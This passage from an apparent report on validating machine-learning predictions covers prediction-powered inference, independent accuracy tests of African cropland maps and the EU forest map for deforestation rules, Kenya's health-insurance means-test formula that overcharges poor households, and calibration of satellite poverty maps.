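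Lu and colleagues recommend that map producers publish a random sample of labelled points that were not used to train or tune the map, and explain how they drew it. Patrick Behrer repeats this advice to economists in the World Bank's *Improving satellite data for economists*. He notes that the usual published accuracy tables are not enough, because users need the individual labels to correct their own regressions.

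### Choosing which cases to label

So far every case has had the same chance of getting a label. Active statistical inference instead gives a higher chance to cases that the model is likely to get wrong. If π is the chance of labelling a case, the estimate becomes the average over all n cases of

f + (Y − f) / π if the buyer labels the case, and f if not.

Dividing by π keeps the estimate unbiased, as the weights in a stratified survey do. The variance is smallest when π is proportional to the model's root mean squared error on cases of that kind. In the recall example, the 10% of unflagged land that has a 30% crop probability should get about 54 of the 200 visits to unflagged land instead of 20. This reduces the margin of error for recall from 13.3 points to 11.6.

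Nobody knows the model's typical error in advance, so the buyer has to infer it from the model's uncertainty, which may be misleading. Cases where the model is confidently wrong are rarely labelled, and the few that are labelled get very large weights. A wrong answer with a 1% chance of selection counts as a hundred wrong answers. The satellite models that stayed confident under heavy cloud would cause this problem.

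Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, reproduced the problem with a Pew survey taken after an election. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate with a model deliberately trained on little data. Choosing respondents by the model's uncertainty gave less precise results than choosing them uniformly. Their method mixes the two rules, leaning towards uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores look unreliable, and did better than either. The intervals from all three approaches contained the true rate about 90% of the time, as intended, so sampling by poor scores wastes labels without biasing the result.

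Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learn from the data how steeply the chance of labelling a case should rise with uncertainty, and adjust this to the quantity the buyer wants to estimate. In a test on chest X-rays, they compared how common an enlarged heart was among patients above and below 40. Their method was about as precise as a uniform sample with nearly three times as many labels and no predictions. A welfare office comparing poverty in two districts has the same kind of problem. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide one budget between labels and several models that differ in price and accuracy.

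Other methods change the sampling plan as labels arrive. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) covers labels collected in several waves. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, 2026) chooses each new case using the labels collected so far. On eight datasets, this method was usually more efficient than an earlier one that considers cases in a fixed order, but comparisons with uniform sampling showed that the extra adaptivity can also reduce precision.

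Most of these tests hide labels that already exist and reveal the ones the method picks, so every label costs the same. That is realistic for experts reading images. For a field team, scattered plots with uncertain predictions may cost much more to reach than the same number of plots in a few villages, so a simple stratified sample could be a better use of the budget.

### Limits of the correction

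The labelled sample must be a probability sample. If the ministry had labels only from roadsides, and the crop map missed as much cropland there as it wrongly added, the correction would be about zero and the estimate would stay at 10%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues offer versions of the method for labels that come from a different place, but these need the same assumptions as label-free estimates. One version, which assumes label shift, successfully counted plankton in 2014 images using labels from 2013, although the ratio of plankton to other matter differed between the two years. In the green-pixel example, correcting for either covariate shift or label shift would greatly overstate the crop share if much of the green were wetland grass.

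The model must also stay the same. Mozer warns that providers of language models often update them without notice, so a buyer might measure the errors of one version and apply the correction to predictions from another.

A correction for the whole region can be wrong for its parts. Suppose the north and south are the same size and the map shows 10% cropland in each, but the true shares are 10% and 13%. The average correction is 1.5 points, so both halves get an estimate of 11.5%, which hides the difference between them. Mozer shows that more labels do not reduce this kind of bias. The ministry has to calculate a separate correction for each half, so each half needs enough labels of its own.

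Correcting an average does not fix the individual predictions. After the ministry raises its cropland estimate from 10% to 11.5%, the map still misses the same fields and wrongly labels the same pastures as cropland. The gap between the accuracy of the average and that of the individual predictions is even wider for household income. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) explains that predictions with modest accuracy for individuals can still make a survey average more precise, and gives a version of the method for surveys with unequal weights. For example, if predicted and true incomes have a correlation of 0.6, adding the predictions makes a survey of 400 households as precise as one of 625. But if guessing the average income for every household would typically be wrong by $100, the model's predictions would still be wrong by about $80, even after the best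 linear adjustment. A welfare office could use them to estimate its applicants' average income, but would make many mistakes if it used them to decide who gets a benefit.

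## What validation found in cropland and forest maps

Many users of public maps need accurate information about particular places as well as accurate totals. Food-security agencies use cropland maps to decide which pixels to monitor, and importers can use forest maps to check whether a farm stands on recently cleared land. Two large checks, one of cropland maps in Africa and one of a European Commission map of the world's forests, found that the maps were about 90% accurate overall but wrong about much of the land their users cared about.

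### Eleven cropland maps in eight African countries

Kerner and colleagues compared 11 public cropland maps of sub-Saharan Africa. The maps date from 2009 to 2020, and their pixels range from 10 metres to 1 kilometre across. The team tested them on 3,386 reference points in eight countries; 740 of the points were cropland. In seven countries, the team drew points at random from the whole territory. In Mali, where cropland is rare, it divided the country into four zones by average greenness and drew the same number of points from each.

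Trained readers labelled every point without knowing what any of the maps showed there. They used satellite images with 3-metre pixels for each month of the growing season, and sharper images in Google Earth. They called a point cropland if they saw signs of sowing, growth or harvest within a 12-month period. Two readers labelled each point in most countries, three in Rwanda and four in Togo, and the team kept only the points on which they all agreed.

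Dropping the disputed points probably inflates the maps' scores, as deleting suspicious points does, because most of the disagreement between the 11 maps lay along the edges of cropland areas, where people are also likely to disagree. The scores for Mali may also be less certain than their standard errors suggest, because the study's formulas weight points by how much land each map labels as crop but don't account for the four greenness zones.

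The table gives the average scores of the 11 maps in each country. F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.

| Country | Crop points / all points | Average accuracy | Average F1 | Land on which all 11 maps agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 10 / 447 | 92% | 0.21 | 70% |
| Uganda | 26 / 233 | 78% | 0.44 | 29% |
| Kenya | 36 / 573 | 90% | 0.56 | 61% |
| Togo | 51 / 182 | 78% | 0.58 | 24% |
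| Zambia | 20 / 489 | 94% | 0.58 | 50% |
| Malawi | 31 / 154 | 81% | 0.60 | 22% |
| Tanzania | 431 / 1,201 | 82% | 0.62 | 44% |
| Rwanda | 43 / 107 | 76% | 0.71 | 16% |

The maps' average accuracy was lowest in Rwanda, where their F1 was highest, and second highest in Mali, where their F1 was lowest. The map from Esri, a mapping software company, had the highest accuracy in Mali, about 97%, but labelled none of the ten cropland points there as cropland.

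In Mali, average precision was 15%, so most of the land that the maps showed as cropland was something else. The maps may still recognise Malian fields as well as Rwandan ones, because the rarity of cropland in Mali could account for the whole gap in accuracy. The average recall and precision in Rwanda imply that the maps there wrongly flagged about 15% of the land without crops. A map with the same recall and false alarm rate would have an F1 of only about 0.17 if 2% of the points were cropland, as in Mali. Whatever the cause, someone using one of these maps to monitor Malian harvests would be looking mostly at land without crops.

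### Agreement and majority voting

In every country, less than 0.5% of the land was marked as cropland on all 11 maps. This figure exaggerates the disagreement, because it can't be higher than the share of cropland on the map that shows the least, and Esri's map showed only 17% of the cropland in Tanzania. Pixels on which the maps split five to six are stronger evidence of error, because at least five maps must be wrong on each of them, whichever answer is correct. These pixels covered 24% of Rwanda.

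Nearly all the pixels on which the maps agreed were classified as not cropland, so the agreement rate mostly reflects how much of a country is obviously not farmed. Mali had the highest agreement and the worst F1, and Rwanda had the lowest agreement and the best F1. A buyer who judged the maps by their agreement would have trusted them most in Mali.

Kerner and colleagues also combined the maps by majority vote, counting a pixel as cropland if at least six maps classified it as cropland. The combined map had an average F1 of 0.65, the same as the two best single maps, WorldCover from the European Space Agency and GLAD from the University of Maryland. But in every one of the eight countries except Zambia, at least one single map had a higher F1 than the combined map. In Mali, the combined map scored 0.28, against 0.46 for the map from Digital Earth Africa.

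The maps' votes are not independent, because some of the maps share sources. One of the 11, by Nabil and colleagues, uses the best of four earlier maps in each farming zone, and three of those four are also among the 11. It relies mostly on a map called GFSAD, which in effect is counted nearly twice. The two maps have the same average precision (51%) and recall (74%).

The maps also define cropland differently. GFSAD includes fallow land and plantations of coffee, tea and rubber, while WorldCover and GLAD exclude tree crops. The readers counted only land with signs of sowing, growth or harvest within a year, so part of the measured error comes from differing definitions.

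### What the map makers had published

Nine of the 11 makers had published accuracy figures. The table shows them beside the averages that Kerner and colleagues found across the eight countries. The two sets are not strictly comparable, because the makers' figures cover larger areas and some measure accuracy across many kinds of land cover.

| Map | Maker's published figure | Precision found | Recall found |
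|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCover | Cropland in Africa: precision 71%, recall 51% | 72% | 65% |
| Copernicus | Cropland in Africa: precision 62%, recall 57% | 51% | 67% |
| Nabil and colleagues | Africa: precision 94%, recall 62% | 51% | 74% |
| GLAD | Africa: accuracy 96.5% | 68% | 68% |
| GFSAD | Africa: accuracy 93.7% | 51% | 74% |
| Digital Earth Africa | Accuracy 84% to 90% in three African regions | 56% | 81% |
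| Dynamic World (Google) | World: 88.9% for crops | 63% | 30% |
| Esri | World: accuracy 85% | 63% | 38% |
| GlobCover | World: accuracy 73% | 34% | 55% |

The makers of WorldCover and Copernicus published precision and recall for African cropland, and the independent test found broadly similar values, so users could have known roughly how accurate those maps were. WorldCover's published figures look the weakest of those for Africa, yet it was among the best maps in the test. A buyer who picked the highest published number would instead have chosen GLAD, which did equally well, or GFSAD, which did worse.

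Some published accuracy figures were correct but gave no useful warning of errors in the map. Digital Earth Africa reported 90.3% accuracy for eastern Africa, and Kerner and colleagues measured 91% in Kenya. But the map's precision in Kenya was 43%, so more than half of the land it showed as cropland there was not cropland. A figure for a large zone can also hide low accuracy in one country. GFSAD's published accuracy was 91.3% for a zone that includes Kenya and Malawi, but Kerner and colleagues measured 92% in Kenya and 77% in Malawi.

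Comparing the maps with one another showed that many of them had to be wrong, but random samples with reference labels in each country were needed to show which ones, and whether they labelled other land as cropland or missed real cropland. The makers' technical specifications would have been a poor substitute. Maps with smaller pixels tended to have higher precision but no better recall, and among the nine maps with pixels of 100 metres or less, the coarser ones had a slightly higher F1. Maps made for a year close to the reference year did only a little better than older ones. All of these correlations are uncertain because they are based on 11 maps.

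The choice of map also affects the estimates that agencies derive from it. Kerner and colleagues used each map to select cropland pixels and plotted their average greenness over the season, as monitoring systems do to spot failing harvests. In Malawi, Tanzania, Rwanda and Zambia, average greenness was considerably higher with GlobCover than with the other maps. The curves differed most in Kenya, where the maps agreed on 61% of the land, but almost all of that was land they classified as non-cropland.

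Crop models have improved since these maps came out, but tests from 2026 give no reason to skip local checks. In the comparison by Goyal and colleagues described earlier, models built on AlphaEarth lost most of their accuracy when moved between the United States and India. That is indirect evidence about Africa, but the public reference points from the eight countries there would allow a direct test of any new map.

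### The European Commission's forest map

The European Union's deforestation regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, oil palm, rubber, soy and wood. Companies that sell these products in the EU must show, among other things, that the products do not come from land that was forest on 31 December 2020 and has since become farmland. They must also provide the coordinates of the plots, so a map of the world's forests in 2020 offers a quick check. If a cocoa farm stands where the map shows forest, somebody may have cleared the land after the cut-off date.

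The Commission's Joint Research Centre made such a map, with 10-metre pixels. *GFC2020* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) describes its second version. The main difficulty is that the regulation defines forest partly by how people use the land. Forest is an area of more than half a hectare with trees taller than 5 metres and a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground, or with trees able to reach those thresholds. It includes felled areas that will regrow. It excludes land mainly under farming or urban use, even if it has tall trees, so a cocoa farm under shade trees is not forest.

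Satellites record trees more easily than land use, so the team combined 35 existing datasets in two steps. It first mapped every area that any of several sources showed as tree-covered, and added land that had probably lost its trees only temporarily, to logging or fire. It then removed trees that were too short or stood on farmland or in cities, which excluded 578 million hectares, or 11% of the world's tree cover. Farms that grow crops under trees accounted for only about 2.5 million of those hectares, because hardly any global data show where such farms are.

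To test the map, the Joint Research Centre reused 21,752 sample locations from an earlier land-cover project and had 13 experts relabel them from detailed images. A second group, mostly from outside the centre, relabelled 4,000 of them, including all those where the first reader had been unsure. The two rounds agreed on 92.8% of cases, so some of the apparent errors in the map may be errors in the labels.

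The map was right on 91.5% of land. It showed forest on 33.6% of land, while the labels put the true share at 30.0%. Of the area mapped as forest, 18% was not forest (commission error), and the map missed 8% of the true forest (omission error). The sample is large enough that the margins on these figures are one percentage point or less. The results differ by region:

| Region | Accuracy | Mapped forest that is not forest | True forest that the map misses |
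|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 92.1% | 24.6% | 9.2% |
| North and Central America | 92.6% | 18.1% | 7.1% |
| South America | 88.6% | 16.5% | 6.2% |
| Asia | 94.9% | 12.5% | 12.2% |
| Europe | 89.5% | 22.5% | 5.5% |
| Oceania | 89.6% | 12.6% | 25.0% |
| Russia | 88.7% | 18.1% | 2.6% |

The forest map's overall accuracy is higher in Africa than worldwide, but its commission error there is the worst of any region. As in Mali, a large area of land that is easy to classify raises the accuracy figure. Bourgoin and colleagues attribute the African errors mainly to tree crops and to dry, open landscapes where forest gradually gives way to savannah. Colditz and colleagues, who ran the accuracy assessment, also cite mixtures of shrubs and bushes, and uncertainty about the exact position of sample points near forest edges.

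### Cocoa and coffee under shade trees

The regulation's users mostly care about one kind of land, farms that grow the listed crops. In the public discussion of the map, Meine van Noordwijk of the research organisation World Agroforestry argued that the published error rates do not measure how well the map classifies these farms. He proposed instead taking plots that already produced cocoa, coffee or rubber before 2020 and counting how many the map wrongly shows as forest. He wrote that several studies had put that share at around 60%. The equivalent error for all non-forest land is 8.6%, but most non-forest land is desert, grassland or open fields, which are easy to tell from forest.

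Suppose a chocolate company buys from 1,000 shaded cocoa farms, 20 of which stand on land cleared after 2020. If the map detects the former forest at 92% of those 20 farms, it flags 18 of them. If it also shows forest on 60% of the other 980, it flags 588 farms that comply with the rule. Only 3% of the flagged farms would then be on land cleared after 2020, although the published precision for forest is 82%. Both figures can be right, because the published one covers all the forest on the map and the 3% covers only the company's cocoa farms.

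Bourgoin and colleagues replied that a global map needs a global assessment, that such plot records are seldom public, and that no worldwide set of them exists. Their two other pieces of evidence give lower error rates than van Noordwijk's. In their own sample, the map showed about 20% of the points with farm trees as forest, with a cluster of errors in West Africa, especially Cameroon. Compared with separate maps of tree crops, it showed forest on 6% of the cocoa plantations in Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana, 7% of oil palm and 31% of rubber, counting only pixels that the crop maps rated at least 90% likely to be that crop.

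These figures probably understate the problem for shaded farms. The 20% covers farm trees of every kind, including orchards and open plantations, and is a raw count that ignores the sampling weights. The crop maps are themselves models based on satellite images, and a pixel where cocoa grows under tall trees is less likely to reach the 90% threshold. The overlap with forest rose when the team lowered that threshold to 70%. The experts who labelled the sample also viewed the canopy from above, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as the map. Using plots whose use is known from the ground avoids this problem.

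The 60% figure rests on studies of particular countries, including Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Peru, and several of those studies were still awaiting publication when van Noordwijk cited them. The recorded plots may also not represent all farms. But Mongabay reports similar early findings from Mexico, where researchers checked 600 coffee plots, many of them decades old, and three-quarters wrongly appeared on the maps they used to break the rule. Melvin Lippe of Germany's Thünen Institute, who works on that project, said traditional coffee farms "really look like a forest". The article does not name the maps, so the figure isn't direct evidence against the Commission's maps.

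Many other maps have the same weakness. *Assessing the Suitability of Available Global Forest Maps as Reference Tools* (Freitas Beyer, Köthke and Lippe, 2025) reviewed 21 public datasets, and according to Mongabay only two measured everything in the regulation's definition of forest. Most showed too much forest, while some that relied on tree height missed sparse woodland.

National maps may do better for cocoa. ConfectioneryNews' *Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire's cocoa maps more accurate than global datasets* reports that the two countries' official maps were the most accurate of 14 datasets that cocoa companies use. The World Cocoa Foundation, an industry body, and the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT, a research organisation, scored the datasets against 31 criteria. The article gives no error rates and does not list the Commission's map among those tested, so it supports local maps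 in general more than any particular ranking. In the Joint Research Centre's own comparisons with national and regional maps in Europe, Côte d'Ivoire, Brazil and North America, the maps agreed on 66% to 87% of land. Definitions again explain some of the difference. Côte d'Ivoire and Cameroon count land as forest only if trees cover at least 30% of it, three times the EU's threshold.

Solidaridad, a development organisation, describes a way to reduce these errors in *Mitigating False Positives in Agroforestry Supply Chains* (2026). The method combines detailed satellite images with information from the field, and had a reported false-flag rate of 4% to 11% on small coffee and cocoa farms. These are Solidaridad's own results from pilot areas. At those rates, the invented chocolate company would have to clear 39 to 108 compliant farms instead of 588.

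### Version 3, the deadline and the Commission's reply

The Joint Research Centre released a third version of the map, dated 28 November 2025. It keeps the two-step method and uses the newer Copernicus global land cover map, which the team had expected to improve the tree-cover layer. *Methodology, Accuracy Assessment and Comparison* (Bourgoin, Verhegghen and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy improved and that the map's global forest area now closely matches FAO's estimate. Version 2 had shown 9.5% more forest than FAO. The matching total does not show how much better version 3 is on shaded farms.

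The same report introduces a map that separates primary, naturally regenerating and planted forest. Wood suppliers need this distinction because the regulation also forbids some conversions from one type to another. An outside test of the map's preliminary version found that its accuracy varied between forest types. *Briefing Notes* from NCASI, a research body that serves the American forest industry, conclude that the map may help with a first screening but may not be useful for showing compliance.

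The EU has postponed the regulation twice. According to the European Commission, large and medium companies must now comply from 30 December 2026, and micro and small ones from 30 June 2027. Small firms that the older EU Timber Regulation already covered must also meet the December date. Wood Central's *Timber Faces Its EUDR Deadline a Full Year Before Every Trade* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed this timetable in July. The December date was still in place at the end of October, when Euronews published *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026).

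The Commission responds to critics that its map is not mandatory, exclusive or legally binding. Whether a plot overlaps with mapped forest does not by itself determine whether it complies with the rules. Companies choose their own evidence and are responsible for the result. Bourgoin and colleagues also argue that overestimating forest is safer than underestimating it, because a closer check will correct a wrongly flagged farm, while cleared forest that the map missed may never be checked. They advise companies to supplement the map with national maps, ground samples or geotagged photographs.

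The makers had therefore warned users more fully than most of the cropland map makers did. They published commission and omission errors by continent and stated that the map greatly overestimates forest in some coffee and cocoa regions. But they gave no error rate for shaded farms, and one can't be inferred from the overall accuracy of 91%. Critics estimated that rate by starting with plots whose history they already knew.

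Whether the Commission's reply is sufficient depends on what companies do when a map flags a farm. Lippe points out that a company and a government agency may reach different conclusions about the same farm because they use different maps. He also fears that large buyers will avoid smallholders altogether, since dropping a flagged farmer can cost less than proving the map wrong. In that case, no one would do the closer check that is supposed to correct the map's mistakes.

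## What validation found in public programmes

A company can pay for a closer check when a forest map wrongly flags a cocoa farm, but a household misjudged by a public programme usually has to prove the mistake itself, and it may lose money or medical care in the meantime. Outsiders can rarely say how often programmes make such mistakes, because the agency that makes the decisions also holds most of the evidence.

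### Kenya's health insurance contributions

In October 2024, Kenya's Social Health Authority replaced the National Hospital Insurance Fund, a public insurer that informal workers could join for a flat 500 shillings a month. Registration is now mandatory, and informal households pay 2.75% of their income, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. About 83% of the workforce is informal and has no reliable income records, so the authority uses a proxy means test. Each household answers questions about its home, possessions and members, and a formula predicts its income from 43 variables.

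In May 2026, Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian published the first detailed test of the formula. Africa Uncensored had asked the authority for the formula in August 2025 and received nothing until the Ombudsman intervened. In November, the authority disclosed the type of formula, the variables and the survey it had used for training, but not each variable's weight.

The formula is a linear regression that predicts the logarithm of consumption per person, with separate weights for urban and rural households. Its training data came from a 2021 survey of about 17,000 households by the national statistics bureau. The survey recorded each household's consumption, meaning the value of the goods and services it uses, which people tend to report more accurately than income.

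The reporters obtained the survey from the statistics bureau and rebuilt the model:

1. They matched the 43 variables to the survey's questions.
2. They separated urban from rural households and set aside 20% of each group for testing.
3. They fitted a regression to the other 80%.
4. They predicted consumption for the test households and compared it with the bureau's figures.

The rebuilt model explained 66% of the variation in consumption among urban households and 46% among rural ones. It overpredicted consumption for 80% of the poorest households and predicted it correctly for 16%. It underpredicted consumption for more than 60% of the wealthiest. Because contributions are a fixed share of predicted consumption, most of the poorest households would pay too much and most of the wealthiest too little.

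The reporters also calculated the exclusion error, the share of poor households that a model classifies as not poor (one minus recall, with "poor" as the positive class). Of the poorest 40% of households, the model placed 39% above that group. Of the poorest quarter, it placed more than half too high. Such errors are normal for proxy means tests. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for the Australian aid agency that found exclusion errors of 44% to 71% in four countries, although these rates also depend on how many households a programme counts as poor.

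The model was more likely to miss some poor households, including those with electricity, a head who had finished secondary school, or mostly female members. Households with electricity are less often poor, but the model relies on that pattern so heavily that it misses many poor households that have electricity.

### Why the formula overcharges the poor

Two families may give identical answers although one spends half as much as the other. The formula gives both the same prediction, and the prediction that minimises its errors is near the average of their spending, which is too high for the poorer family and too low for the richer one. Statisticians call this shrinkage towards the mean.

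For a least-squares regression, R² gives the size of the effect. If Y is the true value and Ŷ the prediction, the amount by which the average prediction moves for each unit of Y is

Cov(Ŷ, Y) / Var(Y) = Var(Ŷ) / Var(Y) = R².

The Kenyan model works with logarithms, so R² acts as an exponent. A rural household that consumes half the typical amount would, on average, be predicted to consume about 0.5^0.46, or 73%, of the typical amount. That is 45% more than it actually consumes, so its contribution would also be 45% too high. An urban household in the same position would be predicted to consume 63% of the typical amount, which is 27% too high. A rural household that consumes twice the typical amount would be charged about 31% too little. Surveying more households would hardly change these figures unless it also led to questions that predict consumption better.

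The designers knew about this effect. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design for a consultancy, told the reporters that the government had to choose which error to reduce. It prioritised assessing wealthy households correctly. Khaoya reasoned that a rich household that pays too little will never report it, while a poor household that pays too much can appeal.

This makes appeals the main way of correcting the errors. But as with the refused welfare applicants described earlier, the number of successful appeals would not show how many people had been overcharged. The published investigation gives no figures for appeals.

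### The warning before launch and the authority's reply

The government commissioned a check of the model from IDinsight, a consultancy, which delivered its conclusions to the authority at the end of September 2024, days before the system started. IDinsight called the model "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". The training survey contained few households from the poorest areas, and Kenyans had been through several economic shocks since the interviews. IDinsight expected the model to miscalculate contributions unless the authority retrained it on new data, but no such data existed.

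IDinsight therefore proposed using one model to sort households into low, middle and high incomes, and further models to place them in narrower bands. Fixed rules would then override some results, for example by moving every household whose head was not working to the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. IDinsight estimated that these changes would improve predictions for low-income households by 7%. It also wrote that, without current and nationally representative data, it could not state the model's accuracy, specificity (the share of negative cases that a model gets right) or sensitivity (also called recall).

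The authority therefore launched the system without a current accuracy figure, and the public learned of the warning only when reporters obtained the document. The reporters tested the proposed adjustments on the 2021 survey and found that they made the model worse, reducing the share placed in the correct band from 54% to 47%. The reporters' finding and IDinsight's may both be right, because IDinsight had also collected its own data, and rules that suit households in 2024 could fit the older survey badly. According to The Elephant's version of the investigation, IDinsight replied that improving the model's overall performance was outside its contract. It is unclear whether the authority ever adopted the changes, and its November 2025 disclosure described the original formula.

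The authority answered the investigation on 6 May 2026, according to People Daily's *SHA responds to Africa Uncensored exposé over varying charges and salary deductions* (2026). It said that significant inaccuracies were unlikely because universities, research institutions and development partners had helped develop the tool. It also said that 92% of the informal households it had assessed were charged 850 shillings a month or less, and 45% were charged between 300 and 500.

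Those percentages describe the model's predictions, so they cannot measure their accuracy. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) gives the example of a farming family that earns 11,000 shillings a month but has a predicted income of 18,500. At 2.75% of income, the family should pay about 303 shillings, but it would be charged 509 and still be counted among the 92%.

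The authority's better argument was its comparison with the old insurer, which charged 500 shillings to someone earning 10,000 and 1,700 to someone earning a million. Even a flawed prediction of income could produce fairer contributions than that. For the farming family, however, the new charge is almost the same as the old flat fee.

People Daily's account also gives an error rate of 80% to 90% for people in general, but in the published test the 80% refers only to the poorest households.

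### What the Kenyan test leaves open

The rebuilt model may differ from the real one, because the authority may have cleaned the data or adjusted the results in ways it did not disclose. But the rebuilt model's R² values are close to those in a working paper on a similar model, co-written by someone who helped develop the authority's system. Shrinkage would also affect any version of the regression.

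The larger uncertainty comes from the test data. The test households came from the same survey as the training data, so the results show how well the formula would have worked in 2021 with answers given to survey interviewers. In use, the formula processes answers that people enter in an online form, sometimes with a volunteer's help. Some people may leave out possessions, which would lower their predicted incomes and offset part of the overcharging. The authority says it also fills in some answers from government databases. Nobody outside the authority can tell the net effect of these differences.

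To measure the errors directly, the authority would have to interview a random sample of the households it has assessed and record their spending. It is well placed to do this because it can draw the sample from its existing register.

Lighthouse Reports did not compare the formula with other ways of finding poor households, which also make errors. KEMRI-Wellcome's *Who Is Poor?*, a brief from August 2025, describes an earlier Kenyan programme that paid insurance premiums for the poor. Counties relied on community volunteers and village elders to list eligible households, and some also used a proxy means test. The researchers concluded that political interference and weak administration led counties to include some ineligible households and leave out eligible ones. Their evidence came from interviews and documents, so the brief gives no error rate to compare with the 39%.

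The system was still in use in November 2026. In July, President William Ruto announced plans to drop means-tested university funding, and a senator, Boni Khalwale, urged him to apply the same reasoning to health insurance, according to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026). Around August, 32.2 million people were registered but only 5 million were paying premiums, according to Kahenda's *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums*. In a speech on 18 November, Ruto put registrations at 33.7 million, compared with about 8 million under the old insurer in 2022, a claim that allAfrica's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026) examines. Some people may not pay because they can't afford the contributions, but others may be waiting until they are ill, so the payment rate is a poor measure of the formula's accuracy.

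### Shrinkage in poverty maps

Poverty maps estimate wealth for whole neighbourhoods instead of households, usually from satellite images or phone records. Their estimates shrink towards the mean for the same reason the Kenyan formula's do, because villages that look the same in satellite images get the same prediction.

*Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) tested a model that predicts wealth from satellite images in 30 African countries. The reference labels came from about 69,000 survey clusters, each covering 20 to 30 households in one village or neighbourhood. The surveys score wealth from 0 to 100 according to what households own. The model explained about 75% of the variation between clusters not used in its training. For each point of difference in true wealth, its predictions differed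 by 0.79 points on average.

Suppose the average score is 32. A village with a true score of 10 would get a prediction of about 15, and a town with a true score of 70 would get about 62. The poorest places look richer than they are, and the map understates inequality. It also understates the effects of aid, because a project that raised wealth by 10 points would appear to have raised it by 7.9.

Prediction-powered inference can correct this, but it needs new labels from the place under study. Pettersson and colleagues wanted a correction that the map's producer could make once for every later user. Their simpler method, linear calibration, has two steps:

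1. On labelled places that the model has not trained on, fit the line prediction = k × true value + m.
2. For every other place, replace the prediction with (prediction − m) / k.

With k = 0.79 and an average of 32, m is about 6.7, and the village's prediction of 14.6 is corrected back to 10. The second method, Tweedie's correction, bases the size of each adjustment on how common the predicted value is, so it does not assume a straight-line relationship.

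The team tested Tweedie's correction on average wealth in local administrative regions, where it raised the slope between true and predicted averages from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. In regions with at least 100 clusters, the slope reached 0.99. The team also used the maps to compare places with and without World Bank or Chinese aid projects, and checked the results against the surveys. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, the uncorrected map scored 0.958 and the corrected one 0.998. Prediction-powered inference did better once enough new labels were available.

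These corrections suit research on averages better than decisions about particular places. Linear calibration stretches the whole scale without changing how places rank, so an agency that funds the lowest-ranked quarter of villages would choose the same ones after the correction. The correction also enlarges random errors. With an R² of 0.75, the typical error for a single place would grow by about 15%, even though the averages improve.

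The corrections also assume that k is the same wherever people use the map. In the test, the team measured k on a random portion of the same surveys, so the calibration and test data came from the same countries. In a country with no recent survey, k could differ, and nobody could check without collecting labels there. Pettersson and colleagues warn against treating corrected predictions as fully unbiased.

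### Assets and consumption in Sri Lanka

Correcting a map also can't help if its labels measure the wrong thing. Most poverty maps are trained on data about what people own, because assets are easy to record, but many aid programmes define poverty by what people consume. A family that loses its income may keep its television and brick walls for years, so a map based on assets could miss its poverty.

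*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) tested maps of 13,985 small areas in Sri Lanka, made from 2013 phone records, satellite images and other geographic data. The reference was an asset index built from the 2012 census, which records housing, utilities, sanitation and possessions. When the best models selected the poorest quarter of areas, they found 83% of those that the index ranked poorest. Ranking areas by how dark they are at night found 45%.

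The team then compared the index itself with official estimates of consumption poverty for 331 larger districts. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.65. Of the 25 districts with the most consumption poverty, 17 were also among the 25 poorest on the index. Chance would produce about two, but a map that copied the index perfectly would still miss eight of the 25.

The study did not compare the models' predictions directly with consumption poverty, and the team warns against combining the two sets of results because they concern different areas and cut-offs. Combining them would also reveal little about how well a model finds consumption poverty. In a made-up example, a model's 25 choices include 22 of the 25 poorest districts on the index. The model would find only 14 of the districts with the most consumption poverty if it included all eight of the index's wrong choices and its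 three other choices were also wrong. It could find as many as 20 if it included all 17 of the index's correct choices and its three other choices were correct.

The official estimates are also imperfect. They combine a household survey from 2012–13 with the same census that supplied the asset index, so errors in the census could affect both rankings and make them look more alike than they should.

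Results also varied widely by province around the national figure of 83%. When trained on eight provinces and tested on the ninth, the model found 94% of the poorest quarter in Western Province, which includes the most urbanised part of the country, but only 46% in Northern Province, where there had been a war. Poor urban areas may be missing from the test, because all 1,925 areas the team labelled as poor for training were rural. The team says this reflects the index and does not show that cities have no poverty.

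The study covers Sri Lanka in 2012 and 2013. Nobody has shown that the map would work today, and repeating the test would require phone records, which the operators control. Algama and colleagues recommend never excluding a household from support solely because of a low predicted poverty score.

### What household surveys showed about targeting aid

Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond Point Predictions* how far a government could rely on satellite-based wealth maps when choosing which neighbourhoods receive aid. Their data covered roughly 70,000 surveyed neighbourhoods in 38 African countries. Their model was about as accurate as the best earlier ones, with an R² of 0.75, but for its predicted ranges to contain the surveyed score 90% of the time, they typically had to span 28.7 points on the 100-point wealth scale. Around the average score, a range that wide runs from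 homes with basic floors and few possessions to homes with a television and a refrigerator.

They then set a poverty line at 20 points and compared three ways of classifying neighbourhoods. The second and third leave a neighbourhood undecided if its range of plausible values crosses the line.

| Method | Poor neighbourhoods wrongly cleared | Other neighbourhoods wrongly called poor | Neighbourhoods classified |
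|---|---|---|---|
| Model's best guess | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Standard calibrated ranges | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Ranges calibrated separately for each kind of error | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

Using the map alone would have excluded one poor neighbourhood in five. The third method sets the margin for wrongly cleared places using only surveyed neighbourhoods below the poverty line, and the margin for wrongly flagged places using only those above it. It kept both error rates at the 5% target and still gave a decision in more than two-thirds of cases.

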